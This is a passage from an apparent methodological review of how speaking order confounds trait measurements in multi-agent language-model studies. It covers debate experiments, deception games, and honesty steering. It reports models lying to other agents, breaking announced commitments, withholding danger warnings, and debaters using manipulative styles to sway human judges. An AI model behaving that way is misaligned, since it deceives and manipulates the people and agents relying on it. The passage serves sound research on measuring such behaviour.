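The rules also make it hard to separate the effect of moving first from the effect of a player's role. In the duel, the attacking side's characters always act before the defenders, and the two sides have different skills. ChatGPT-4o may therefore have done better on the defending side because it suited that role rather than because it moved second, much as some models in Liang and Xu's negotiations did better as buyers than as sellers.

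In the card battle, the side with more characters attacks first, so a model can gain the first attack by buying many cheap cards. Anyone who sorted those records by who attacked first would therefore be comparing buying strategies. Yuan and colleagues controlled the move order for each pair, but how that order relates to the first-attack rule is unclear.

Training can also make a model better in one turn position than in the other. The agents in *Strat-Reasoner* (2026) learned to play games as either first or second movers. They did best when tested in the turn order they had trained in, but remained competitive in the other. If general-purpose models have also had more practice moving first than second in some games, or the reverse, that could produce effects with opposite signs like those Yuan and colleagues found.

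### When "first" is only a name

Game records can show what looks like a turn-order effect even when nobody moved first. In the simultaneous Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier, Huynh and colleagues reported that "Agent 1" defected more than "Agent 2". A player who defects while the other cooperates gets the better payoff, so someone who sorted the scores by agent number could mistake this pattern for a first-mover advantage.

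The difference could come from the number itself, since "player 1" often moves first in written descriptions of games. Huynh and colleagues instead suspect it comes from the order in which the prompt mentions the players.

The paper's printed prompt for a related three-player game gives some reason to doubt that explanation. It begins with the agent's own name and then lists the others, so every agent comes first in its own prompt. If the Prisoner's Dilemma prompt had the same form, the number would be the likelier cue.

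Assigned personality is a third possible reason why Agent 1 defected more. Huynh and colleagues told some agents to be cooperative and others to be selfish, and some pairs had one of each. If Agent 1 was usually the selfish agent in those pairs, its instructions could explain the difference.

The finding is also shaky. Huynh and colleagues inferred the strategies by training a classifier on simulated players with known strategies, applying it to the models' ten-round games and keeping the cases where it was more than 90% confident. According to the appendix, Agent 1 mostly used the strategy of defecting in every round. But in the main text's charts of Agent 1's strategies, that strategy accounts for only 10.2% of the total for GPT-4o and 19.7% for Mistral Large. The result is a good reason to test labels, but it is weak evidence that the label "Agent 1" makes models defect.

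The evidence is firmer that an item's position in the prompt can change what a model does. *Legal Is Not Good* (2026) tested small models in a new strategy game that lists the agent's legal actions at each decision. A Llama agent chose the first action listed 72.5% of the time, compared with 29.5% for random choice.

The agent chose the first action mostly because of its position in the list, not because it was a good move. The game normally lists actions in a fixed order, but when the researchers shuffled them, the agent still chose whichever came first 62.4% of the time, compared with 22.1% for a random choice.

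In Huynh and colleagues' game, "Option A" meant defecting and "Option B" meant cooperating, so a model with this habit could look selfish. If both players' prompts listed Option A first, both would defect more often, and comparing Agent 1 with Agent 2 wouldn't reveal the cause.

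## When honesty seems to be rewarded: debates and games that measure truthfulness

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems should argue for opposite answers to a question while a human judge decides who is right. They hoped the truth would win because false claims are harder to defend than to refute. Researchers can test this by counting how often the truthful side wins, but one side has to speak first, and any advantage or disadvantage from speaking first also affects the count.

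### Detective stories judged by 369 people

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious.

Each side spoke three times, first setting out facts, then making its accusation, then rebutting the other side's case. Side A always spoke first, so Side B always had the last word. The 369 human judges never saw the original story. Each read one debate, chose the side they believed, and earned a 50-cent bonus if they picked the real culprit.

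In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as padding its speeches or adding empty jargon. The other four debates, one per story, had no manipulation. The first two rows below are the reported results, and the third follows from them:

| Debates | Judges right, truth spoke first | Judges right, truth spoke second |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63% of 179 | 41% of 190 |
| Without manipulation | 75% of 32 | 32% of 40 |
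| With manipulation | 60% of 147 | 43% of 150 |

The truthful side won just over half of all the debates, with or without manipulation. But a researcher would conclude that debate rewards honesty if the truthful side always opened, and that it rewards falsehood if the other side always did.

### Seat and story changed together

This design can't establish a first-mover effect, although the figures look like a large one. The truthful side opened in two of the stories and replied in the other two, and the order never changed within a story, so any comparison of the two positions also compares one pair of stories with the other.

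Stories can differ a lot in how well the evidence supports the truth, and some may have no clue as good as the heel marks in the stolen-necklace story. Those marks, left in a carpet, pointed to the thief, while an innocent colonel wore a suit with suspiciously large pockets. Among judges who explained their choice, those who relied on physical evidence were right 29 times out of 34, and the rest were right 4 times out of 16.

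Liu and colleagues write that they could estimate the effect of position "without confounding" because they had balanced the speaking order. Balancing prevents a first-speaker advantage from consistently favouring the truth across the whole set of debates, but it doesn't separate the effect of speaking order from the effect of the stories.

Nor does their analysis adjust for the story. For the debates without manipulation, they report that the odds of a correct verdict were 0.16 times as high when the truth spoke second. The raw counts give the same figure:

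$$\frac{13/27}{24/8} \approx 0.16.$$

No statistical adjustment could have separated the two effects, because that requires at least one story in which the truthful side sometimes spoke first and sometimes second.

The accuracy figures for each story show how much is at stake. They appear to cover only the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed:

| Story | Judges right |
|---|---|
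| Our Quarterback Is Missing | 72% |
| The Diamond Necklace | 66% |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | 51% |
| The Missing Briefcase | 29% |

However these stories are divided into two pairs, the stories in at least one pair differ by about 22 points or more. So two stories in which the side arguing for the truth spoke in the same position must have differed by as much as the apparent effect of speaking first.

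The reported p-value, below 0.001, was calculated as if the 369 verdicts were independent evidence about speaking order. But there were only four stories, and all 17 debates about a story used the same two opening statements, so one unusually good opening statement could have swayed about ninety judges.

A fairer test assumes that speaking order had no effect and that chance decided on which two of the four stories the truthful side spoke first. There are six possible pairs, and in one of them the truthful side opens on the two easiest stories and gets the largest possible advantage, 29 points on the figures above. Even the most favourable result would therefore occur by chance one time in six.

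None of this rules out an effect of speaking first. The first speaker introduced the case to judges who knew nothing about it, which could plausibly have been an advantage. The judges' choices would look much the same whether the opening speech swayed them or the honest debater happened to speak first on the easier stories.

The side that spoke first was also always called Side A, so some judges may have preferred it because of that label.

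### When the manipulative side goes first

The main experiment is much sounder because, within every story, Liu and colleagues added each kind of manipulation to Side A in some debates and to Side B in others. On average, manipulation moved judges 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The seat, the story and the truth of the accusation can't explain this average effect.

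The measured effect of manipulation depended on speaking order. Judges chose the manipulative side 67% of the time when it spoke first and 50% when it spoke second. If it had always spoken second, the researchers would have seen an even split and might have concluded that manipulation doesn't work. If it had always spoken first, manipulation would have appeared to add 17 points to an even split, about twice its estimated effect.

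This is the closest real counterpart to the invented game in which unequal seating made honesty seem worth ten points. But it concerns a manipulative style rather than lying. The debaters were told not to make up facts, and the manipulative side accused the real culprit in half of the conditions.

The difference between 67% and 50% in the manipulation figures also isn't independent evidence of a first-speaker advantage, because it reflects the same lead for Side A as the difference between 60% and 43% in the accuracy figures. In the debates with manipulation, judges chose Side A 173 times and Side B 124 times, a lead of about 17 points. If the stories happened to favour Side A, both differences would be affected equally.

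Recognising the manipulation might have protected some judges. The 88 who correctly identified the manipulative side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But Liu and colleagues asked about manipulation only after the verdict, and people may be more likely to call a side manipulative once they have rejected it.

### Language models as judges

Researchers noticed order effects in language-model judges before they ran this experiment on people. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) recounts some of that history. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues documented that model judges could favour an answer because of its position. In 2024, Wang and colleagues (not the team behind *ROAR*) found that a judge could reverse its verdict when the candidates changed places.

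Those experiments test for a context position effect, because the judge can read the same two finished answers in both orders. A debate is harder to rearrange, because a rebuttal moved to the front would answer arguments the judge hasn't read yet.

Liu and colleagues had six language models judge all their debates, but used the verdicts only to select manipulations. They kept a manipulated debate if it moved at least one model towards the manipulative side and none the other way. They didn't compare the models' verdicts with people's, so the large difference found with human judges may not hold for models.

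### Promises in a restaurant

A judge's vote is only one possible reward for honesty. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that announce an action and can then take a different one. The study used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick in groups of five, which played six games for ten rounds each.

A round has three stages:

1. Each agent privately writes down what it plans to do and what it will announce.
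2. The agents announce their intentions one after another, each reading the announcements made before its own.
3. Every agent reads all the announcements and privately chooses its action.

Comparing the stages shows whether an agent broke its word and whether it had planned to. In the groups with the most broken announcements, over 90% of the breaches were already in the private plan. The models wrote these plans on request, so the plans may not reveal how the models reached their decisions.

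A single honesty score for Claude would depend heavily on which game the researcher chose. When all five agents ran on Claude, they never broke an announcement in a game where everyone's reward depends on whoever works least, but they broke 61.9% of their announcements in a game where one player has to volunteer for the group.

The paper's main example of unequal payoffs is the Diner's Dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. The cheap dish is worth $5 to the diner who eats it and costs $2, while the expensive dish is worth $10 and costs $8. Switching to the expensive dish gives a diner $5 more in value and adds only $1.20 to that diner's share of the bill. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each gains $3, but if everyone orders the expensive one, each gains $2.

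Shi and colleagues put one agent in a group with four copies of another model. They tested it as the first to announce and as the last. Because everyone pays the same share, the difference between two diners' payoffs comes entirely from what they ordered:

$$\text{payoff gap} = 5 \times (\text{difference in share of expensive orders}).$$

The reported payoffs are therefore enough to work out roughly how often each agent ordered the expensive dish. A positive gap below means that the lone agent earned more than the other four did on average:

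| Lone agent | Other four | Payoff gap, announcing first | Payoff gap, announcing last | Expensive orders, announcing first | Expensive orders, announcing last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | −1.55 | −2.45 | 69% | 42% |
| Llama | Claude | −2.60 | −2.77 | 48% | 44% |
| GPT | Llama | +1.55 | +4.49 | 34% | 100% |
| Claude | Llama | +4.04 | +3.56 | 89% | 88% |

The last two columns are percentages of the lone agent's own orders. When GPT and Claude played together, neither came out ahead, because both almost always ordered the expensive dish.

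### Did the liars win?

Shi and colleagues think Llama treated a promise to order cheaply as binding and ordered cheaply too, while GPT and Claude treated promises as non-binding and ordered whatever earned them the most. If so, Llama lost money because it trusted the others.

That account fits the groups with GPT reasonably well. When Llama announced first, the reported deception rate was 79% for the four GPT agents and 47% for Llama, and GPT earned more.

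The four Claude agents had a deception rate of only 14%, compared with 55% for Llama, yet Llama lost even more money to them. The Claude agents ordered the expensive dish almost every time and usually said that they would. Llama ordered the cheap dish in about half the rounds, so it must often have done so after the Claude agents had announced expensive orders, and misplaced trust can't explain those choices.

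A simpler explanation is that Llama tends to order the cheap dish whatever the others announce. When all five agents ran on Llama, they broke 98.4% of their announcements, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, and earned almost the full $3 each. Five GPT agents broke 96.7% of theirs, but they did it by promising to order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one, and they earned $2 each.

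If a study compared only honesty and earnings, Llama's results against GPT would therefore suggest that deception raises earnings, while its results against Claude would suggest that honesty does. In both cases, the winners earned more because they ordered the expensive dish more often.

Shi and colleagues also describe mixed groups of GPT and Claude that became more honest without earning more. In the first round, most agents promised to order cheaply and broke that promise. By the fourth, they announced their expensive orders truthfully. Their trust in one another rose from about 1.3 to 4 on a five-point scale, but they earned $2 each throughout because being honest didn't change anyone's order.

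### What speaking last changed

Announcing last left a lone Llama agent worse off. Among GPT agents, its share of cheap orders rose from 31% to 58%, and the payoff gap widened by $0.90 a round. Among Claude agents, the gap widened by only $0.17.

Every agent reads all the announcements before it orders, whether it spoke first or last. Speaking last therefore gives an agent more information only while it is writing its own announcement, and means that no other agent has read that announcement before making theirs. Shi and colleagues suggest that a late speaker has more information and that Llama uses it badly, but any explanation has to show how one of these two differences affects the order the agent places.

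Speaking order had the largest effect on a lone GPT agent among four Llama agents. The GPT agent ordered the expensive dish about a third of the time when it announced first and almost every time when it announced last. A test of whether GPT-5.2 takes advantage of cooperative partners would therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on which of these two positions it used.

Each condition had 20 trials of ten rounds. If an agent never changed its order within a trial, each percentage would reflect only 20 independent choices. Even then, the change for GPT would be much too large to attribute to chance. The change for Llama would be borderline among GPT agents and negligible among Claude agents.

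Another condition gives some reason for caution about all these figures. When two Llama agents announced second and fourth in a group with three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned $2.85 more than the GPT agents. To produce that gap, the GPT agents must have ordered the cheap dish about 90% of the time, although they almost always ordered the expensive dish when only one Llama agent was present. The second Llama agent might have changed the GPT agents' behaviour that much, but the condition may also have been mislabelled.

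Two conference abstracts by Shi and colleagues describe the effect of speaking last differently. In one, they write that minority models that speak later are "exploited more, not less", while in the other they write only that the gap "does not narrow" when the minority model speaks last.

The full results support the stronger wording for Llama in the Diner's Dilemma, but neither wording holds across all six games. In 15 pairings, a lone agent that announced first earned less than the other four. When that agent announced last instead, the gap widened in six pairings, stayed the same in one, and narrowed or disappeared in eight. For example, in a game where players contribute to a shared pool, Llama's shortfall against Claude shrank from 0.36 to 0.08.

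Many of these differences are small and may be due to chance, and they don't support a general rule that the last speaker is at a greater disadvantage. The effect of speaking order depends on the game and on how each model responds.

### Honest and slow

*Four Bridges* removes the fixed speaking order. Casey and colleagues placed four agents in a Minecraft world with four rooms, three of which contain food. The fourth is a death room, and only one agent knows which it is.

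An agent scores 2 points if it has a food room to itself, 1 if it shares the room with one other agent, and nothing if three or more agents share it. An agent in the death room loses a point. The agents talk for 35 seconds, then have another 35 seconds to choose rooms, when they can still talk. Each choice is final, and the others learn of it immediately.

The protocol is asynchronous, so slow models get fewer turns and send fewer messages. A fast agent can also claim a food room before the others have chosen, which gives them a reason to go elsewhere. This works much like a Stackelberg leader's commitment.

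Casey and colleagues reduced the penalty for being slow by secretly accepting choices for 45 seconds after the deadline. This keeps a slow model from losing a point just because its answer arrived late, but it doesn't restore the model's lost turns or free any rooms that others have already claimed.

In the first test, eight models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, each played the informed agent in 49 games. The informed agent's deception rate ranged from 6% of games for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for three other models. Deception here includes staying silent about the danger as well as luring someone into the death room.

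The informed agent had a food room to itself in 91% of all games, and being honest changed that figure little. One reason is that warnings often failed. At least one other agent entered the death room in 81% of the games where the informed agent openly named it, compared with 95% of the other games.

A second experiment seemed to show that honesty is expensive. The informed agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B and the other three on Gemma 4 31B. Casey and colleagues made Qwen more honest in two ways. One was steering, which adjusts the model's internal activity while it runs, and the other was extra training. Each row covers 49 games:

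| Change to Qwen | Deceptive games | Another agent entered the death room | Qwen had a food room to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Steering, strength 0 | 67% | 80% | 76% |
| Steering, strength 12 | 35% | 69% | 71% |
| Steering, strength 24 | 4% | 12% | 35% |
| Steering, strength 36 | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Honesty training | 6% | 22% | 37% |

A steering strength of zero still makes Qwen somewhat more honest. The models, rules and opponents were otherwise the same in every row, so Qwen probably lost its private room in many games because it became more honest. Casey and colleagues can't rule out that the steering also damaged some of its abilities.

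Much of the loss comes from the number of rooms. If everyone avoids the death room, four agents have to use three food rooms, and at least two of them must share. On average, an agent can have a room to itself at most half the time. When one agent enters the death room, the other three can each have a food room to themselves.

The table fits this explanation, since honesty lowered Qwen's chance of getting a private room mainly when the other agents believed Qwen and survived. Between no intervention and steering at strength 12, deception fell by 51 points, but Qwen's chance of a private room fell by only nine. That chance dropped sharply at strength 24, when the other agents mostly stopped entering the death room.

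At the highest strength, Qwen got a private room in only 27% of games, when equally successful agents could have managed up to 50%. Crowding alone doesn't explain this gap. Casey and colleagues point out that the Gemma agents responded faster, so after a warning they could claim the safe rooms before Qwen did. A faster Qwen might have been able to warn them and still take a room for itself.

The steering may also have slowed Qwen down. At the highest strength, Qwen wrote longer warnings, which usually take more time to generate. If that delayed its choice of room, part of the apparent disadvantage of honesty would come from replying more slowly.

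### Can a slow model look dishonest?

An agent's speed can affect its honesty score. An agent that says nothing about the death room counts as deceptive if it had the information, but a slow agent has fewer chances to speak. Its warning may also arrive after the others have chosen.

Casey and colleagues dealt with late messages by judging the informed agent on everything it wrote, including text that never reached the others. They also repeated the classification using only the messages that had arrived. The two classifications differed in 13 of 392 games, so late delivery had little effect on the honesty scores.

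A separate concern is that a model may have too few turns to write a warning, which leaves no warning to classify. Grok 4.6 behaved deceptively in 69% of its games as the informed agent, mostly by withholding information. Its score alone doesn't show whether it would have shared that information if it had more turns.

Lack of time is an unlikely explanation for deception by some of the other models. In another condition, Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew where the death room was, without saying which one. Deception by GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 90% to 0%, and deception by Claude Opus 5 fell from 100% to 18%. The time limits were the same, so these models evidently had time to be honest.

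Grok's deception rate, by contrast, stayed high after the same change. Grok made false statements in 28 games, mostly by denying that it knew where the death room was. Unlike silence, false denials can't be explained by slow replies.

### A false report from the first seat

In these games, the models decide whether to be honest. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the detective debates, instead had the software falsify some reports.

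The experiments used the Stag Hunt, a game about whether to rely on others, in which each agent chooses Stag or Hare. Hare always yields 2, while Stag yields 4 if enough agents choose it and 0 otherwise. In the main version, five copies of one model choose in a fixed order, each seeing the earlier choices, and at least three must choose Stag for it to yield 4.

The software picks some agents at random and reverses their choices. If one of these agents chooses Stag, the others see Hare and a newly written reason for choosing it. The reversed choice also counts in the game. The agents don't know that this can happen or whom it affects.

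Because the design picks these agents at random, no seat is more likely than another to produce false reports. All five agents also run on the same model. A model's character therefore can't explain why a false report came from a particular seat.

In theory, turn order could determine the outcome. Suppose an agent judges whether Stag is worth the risk using only the choices already reported in the current round. With these payoffs, it should choose Stag if at least about 39% of those reports are Stag.

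Suppose that every agent starts out willing to choose Stag, but the software reverses the first one's choice. The only report the second agent sees is Hare, so it also chooses Hare. The third sees two Hares and does the same, as do the fourth and fifth, so the whole group fails because of one false report.

If the software reverses the second agent's choice instead, the third agent sees one Stag and one Hare. Since 50% of the choices it sees are Stag, it chooses Stag, and the remaining agents follow. Four agents choose Stag and the group succeeds. A false report from the last agent also does no lasting harm, because no agent chooses after it in that round.

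The language models were less fragile than the simple rule implies. With one of the five agents affected, the groups succeeded 97.2% of the time. Under the rule, they would have succeeded at most 80% of the time if the random draw picked the first agent in about a fifth of the games.

These figures also limit how much harm a false first report can have done. Even if all the failures occurred when the first agent was affected, they would make up only about 14% of those games:

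$$\frac{1 - 0.972}{0.2} = 0.14.$$

The models may have relied on earlier rounds, or on their own reasoning that Stag was the sensible choice. The estimate assumes the random draw picked the first seat about as often as each of the others, and it covers only games with one affected agent.

Larger numbers of false reports had a large effect, but much of it came directly from the software reversing the agents' choices. With four of the five agents affected, the groups' success rate fell to 12.3%, whereas their original choices would have succeeded 77.8% of the time. If all five choose Stag and the software reverses four of those choices, only one Stag remains, even if the false reports influenced no one.

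Liu, Dalton and colleagues therefore keep the original and reversed choices separate. Anyone who recorded only final success would mistake failures that the software caused directly for failures by misled agents. The original choices aren't a perfect comparison, because agents later in the order had already seen some false reports.

None of the four studies tests every combination of honesty and seat, so the evidence that turn order can distort an honesty result is piecemeal. The manipulative debaters did better from the first seat, and GPT ordered differently when it announced last. Qwen got a private room less often after it became more honest, perhaps partly because its opponents were faster. No published honesty finding from these studies has been overturned by repeating the experiment with the seats balanced.

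## How to separate turn order from an agent's traits

To separate the effect of an agent's trait from the effect of turn order, a researcher has to vary the two independently. In the smallest such design, a two-by-two, the agent either has the trait or lacks it and speaks either first or second, with the same number of games for each of the four combinations.

### Crossing the trait with the seat

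Suppose an honest agent playing a dishonest one wins 70% of games when it moves first and 40% when it moves second. A researcher who always has the honest agent move first will report a 70% win rate for it, but one who has each agent move first in half the games will report 55%.

| Agent | First | Second | Both seats equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Dishonest | 60% | 30% | 45% |

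Relative to a 50% win rate, honesty adds 5 percentage points and going first adds 15, while dishonesty and going second subtract the same amounts. So the honest agent wins 50 + 5 + 15 = 70% of the time when it goes first and 50 + 5 − 15 = 40% when it goes second. In the study where the honest agent always goes first, 30 points of its 40-point lead (70% to 30%) come from turn order.

Only two of the table's four measurements are independent. Whenever the honest agent wins from the first seat, its rival loses from the second, so the bottom row follows from the top one. The table must therefore show the same ten-point advantage for honesty in both seats, whatever the agents are like. This means a head-to-head match can't show whether honesty helps only the agent that moves first.

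To find that out, both agents have to play a common opponent from both seats. The four win rates can then differ freely, and a regression describes them:

$$\text{win rate} = \beta_0 + \beta_H H + \beta_F F + \beta_{HF} HF.$$

Here $H$ is +1 for the honest agent and −1 for the dishonest one, and $F$ is +1 for going first and −1 for going second. The last term is the interaction. In the table above, the coefficients would be 50, 5, 15 and 0. But suppose the results against the common opponent were these:

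| Agent | First | Second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Dishonest | 50% | 40% | 45% |

The averages haven't changed, and the honesty coefficient is still 5. The seat coefficient is now 10. The interaction coefficient is 5 because honesty adds 20 points to an opener's score and nothing to a responder's.

This interaction is so large that the ten-point average effect of honesty describes neither seat. If a trait helps in one seat as much as it hurts in the other, the average shows no effect at all. Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern across models in strategy games, where Gemini 2 Flash did better going first and Qwen-Max did worse.

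An interaction between seat and trait can appear on one scale and not on another. If honest agents win 90% of games from the first seat and 70% from the second, and dishonest ones win 80% and 50%, honesty adds 10 percentage points in the first seat and 20 in the second. But it multiplies the odds of winning by roughly 2.3 in both. A logistic regression, the usual choice for wins and losses, measures effects on the odds and would find almost no interaction. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

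### Rotating three or more agents

Three agents can speak in only six orders, so a researcher can run them all. A simple rotation (ABC, BCA, CAB) needs only three orders and gives each agent each seat once, but B speaks straight after A in two of them and A never speaks straight after B. This imbalance can affect results because an agent may respond differently depending on who spoke just before it. In the Reddit debates of Sachdeva and van Nuenen, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict more often when it spoke directly after Claude.

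Four agents have 24 possible orders, but four well-chosen ones achieve most of the balance:

| Discussion | Seat 1 | Seat 2 | Seat 3 | Seat 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each agent takes each seat once and speaks directly after each of the others once. Discussions 3 and 4 reverse the speaking orders of discussions 1 and 2, so each agent speaks before each of the others in half the discussions. No square of this kind exists for five agents, so they need ten orders.

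Some imbalances remain. Whenever A opens, B speaks next, so if B is easily led, A will look persuasive. Repeating the order each round also creates new adjacent pairs, because the last speaker in one round comes right before the first speaker in the next. Over four rounds, A speaks directly after C seven times but directly after B only four times. Randomly reassigning the models to A, B, C and D for each question evens out these imbalances over many questions.

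*Adapting Rules of Official International Mahjong for Online Players* (2026) reports a tournament of Mahjong programs in which fixed seats produced a different ranking from a format that switched the seats. The researchers then kept the seats fixed but adjusted the scores to compensate for the first-mover advantage, which restored the ranking from the seat-switching format. They repeated this with four of the 24 possible seatings, and the only discrepancy was between two players with very close scores. This correction is useful when the seats can't be switched, but it assumes that a seat is worth the same to every player. If a seat's value varies greatly between players, the correction would help some and hurt others.

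Another option is to reshuffle the speaking order every round, as in Carrot-Parsnip, a deception game for five language models. One player, picked at random, is secretly the Parsnip, and the four Carrots have three rounds of discussion to work out who it is before a vote. Whoever speaks last in one round can't speak first in the next.

Reshuffling stops any agent from keeping a good seat for the whole game, but it balances the seats only on average. Over 50 games, the Parsnip should open the first round about ten times, though anything from five to 15 would be unremarkable. A rotation would make it exactly ten. Reshuffling also makes it harder to measure how a seat affects performance, since every agent holds several seats in each game.

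Even with random seating, a seat effect can hide the trait being measured. In early tests of Carrot-Parsnip, the models tended to suspect whoever went last in the first round because that player hadn't spoken yet. The last player is the Parsnip in a fifth of all games, so a group that always voted this way would catch the Parsnip 20% of the time, no matter how well the Parsnip lied. The designer seems to have solved the problem by forbidding players to draw conclusions about anyone who hadn't yet had a turn.

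### Holding the words and labels fixed

Rotation measures what a seat is worth on average but doesn't explain why. Other controls each remove one possible reason.

If later speakers do better because they have heard more, simultaneous opening statements remove that advantage. The models can still run one at a time, as long as none sees another's statement before writing its own. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of models exchange one-sentence messages before each round of a simple game. The software ran one model after the other but showed both messages only once the second was ready, so neither could be a reply to the other.

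An agent that goes first may also succeed because of what it writes rather than because of its position. To test this, an experimenter can give different agents the same opening text, as if each had written it. In the invented carpet dispute, two rival landlord models would both open by demanding $800, and any difference between their settlements would come from how they negotiated afterwards. If an honest and a dishonest agent did equally well after the same opening, any effect of honesty must have come from the opening. However, a model may continue awkwardly from words it would never have chosen, such as an honest agent that starts with a bluff.

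The name on a message can affect a model's choices as much as the message's text. Lorè and colleagues replayed saved games and measured how much the latest message reduced a model's switching between choices from one round to the next. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the partner's message cut the expected rate of switching by 12.94 percentage points when it appeared under the partner's name, but by only 4.38 points when the software presented the same words as Qwen's own.

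Labels and input positions often change together, so an experimenter also has to vary them independently. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who Convinced Whom?*, using debates between three copies of a model. They took cases where a model had disagreed with a peer and swapped the two texts, so that the model read its peer's answer labeled as its own previous opinion and its own answer labeled as the peer's. They also placed the slot for the model's own opinion before the other responses in half of the trials and after them in the rest.

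Labeling a text as the model's own had 39 to 45 times as large an effect as changing the text's position. The label multiplied the odds of choosing that text's answer over the competing one by 2.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, 3.0 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 for Gemma-4 E4B, while moving the text changed those odds by about 3% at most. This is compatible with the large position effect in *Key Decision-Makers*, which rearranged 80 solutions to logic puzzles, whereas Batra and colleagues moved one answer in an input that held three.

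Removing the labels is simpler than crossing them. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared how often an agent adopted the answer of a peer that had disagreed with it and how often it kept its own. If the peer is a copy of the same model, both answers are equally likely to be right on average, so the two rates should be equal. With the usual labels, Qwen2.5-32B adopted its peer's answer 61 percentage points more often than it kept its own on questions from the MMLU benchmark. Without labels, the gap was about two points.

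Most models that Choi and colleagues tested gave too much weight to the peer, while all three that Batra and colleagues tested gave extra weight to whatever carried their own label. This difference may come from the methods. Choi and colleagues counted the answers that agents wrote in full debates, whereas Batra and colleagues measured the model's preference before it had reasoned about the messages. Researchers can't assume that labels favour early or late speakers, but they have good reason to remove or swap the labels.

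A label can also produce what looks like a turn-order effect. On its first turn, the last agent in a sequential debate has no earlier answer, so nothing in its input carries its own label. If seeing its label on an earlier answer would have made it stick to that answer, it will look more easily swayed when it goes last than it is.

### Replaying a game with one speaker changed

Two separate games differ in many ways besides the trait and the seat. A replay avoids this by starting both versions from the same transcript. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used replays to test whether the way a player talks changes how the others treat it. Seven players, all running on a DeepSeek model, played Werewolf, a game closely related to Mafia, and two of them were secretly werewolves.

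The trait was linguistic range, meaning the variety of words and sentence structures that a speaker uses. The experiment worked like this:

1. The software played 30 games and saved a checkpoint at the start of each day.
2. From each checkpoint, it replayed the day with one player as the designated speaker. A rewriting model turned everything that player said into plainer language, richer language or a neutral paraphrase.
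3. Automatic checks confirmed that a rewrite kept the same targets, recommendations and reasons. If a rewrite failed twice, the other players got the original wording.
4. The software also replayed each day twice with no rewriting, as a control.
5. Every living player took a turn as the designated speaker, which gave 289 combinations of player and day.

All versions of a day shared the same text up to the designated speaker's first rewritten speech, so the comparison is between the same player at the same point in the same conversation, with and without the trait. If some players tend to speak early, that can't distort the comparison.

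The control was essential because the model doesn't give the same reply every time. Replaying the game with no rewriting still changed 14.2% of the other players' votes, and the control figure in a second experiment, on politeness, was 16.0%. A researcher who replayed each day once with plainer language would have seen about 16% of votes change and might have attributed all of that to the language. Plainer language changed only about two percentage points more votes than the control did (95% interval −0.7 to 4.8).

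Plain and rich language each changed votes about four points more often than the neutral paraphrase did, but neither difference was significant after Li and colleagues corrected for their 15 comparisons. The players' trust in the speaker hardly changed.

The average covers every seat, so if plain language hurt only the player who opened the discussion, the other players' results could hide the effect. Sorting the replays by seat would help, but in this version of Werewolf an elected sheriff sets the speaking order and always speaks last, so seats depend on who won the election. A fair comparison of seats would require replaying each checkpoint twice, once with the designated speaker moved to the front and once with it moved to the back.

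Rewriting works better for traits of style than for honesty, because turning a lie into the truth changes the content, which the checks are meant to keep the same. In this game, each speech starts as a structured claim, such as a claim to be a villager, before the model puts it into words. An experimenter could change the claim and keep the style, but the other players would then respond to the new information as well as to the speaker's honesty, and the experimenter couldn't separate the two effects.

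Changing politeness caused a milder version of this problem. Li and colleagues asked two reviewers to check a sample of rewrites. Among those that replaced direct statements with hints, both reviewers judged the meaning preserved in only 8%. The researchers left that style out of the replays.

### When agents choose when to speak

So far the experimenter has decided who speaks when, but in an asynchronous protocol the agents partly decide. In the Mafia games of Eckhaus and colleagues, for example, the agent chose when to send its messages. It sent 211 of the 2,558 messages in 21 games.

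Speed is the easier part to control. The software can hold every message until a fixed time after the agent began to write it. If the slowest model needs eight seconds, releasing all messages after ten removes the head start from a smaller model or faster hardware. An agent's place in the order then depends on its choices rather than its speed.

Those choices may be part of the trait. Go back to the honest agent that wins 70% of games from the first seat and 40% from the second, and suppose that it speaks first in 80% of games because it has no story to prepare. It will win

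$$0.8 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.64,$$

and its rival will win 36%. Its lead is 28 points. If the experimenter makes the two agents share the first seat equally, the lead falls to ten.

Both figures are effects of honesty. The total effect, 28 points, is everything that changes when the agent becomes honest, including when it speaks. The direct effect, 10 points, is what remains when the turn order is held fixed. The other 18 points come from honesty moving the agent to a better position in the order. Adjusting for turn order and reporting 10 points as the whole effect of honesty therefore understates it by 18 points.

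Which figure to use depends on the setting the agent will work in. The total effect matters in an open group chat, where the agent can speak whenever it likes, while the direct effect matters in a system with fixed turns. The 18 points can be attributed to honesty only if honesty made the agent speak early. If the honest agent spoke early only because it ran on faster hardware, the 18 points are due to the hardware, and adjusting for turn order is correct.

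Two experiments can measure both effects. In one, the researcher makes the same agent honest or dishonest at random, by instruction or by steering, and lets it speak when it likes. That gives the total effect. In the other, the researcher also controls the timing, for example by recording when the honest agent spoke and making the dishonest one speak at those moments, and the reverse. With the numbers above, the win rates would be:

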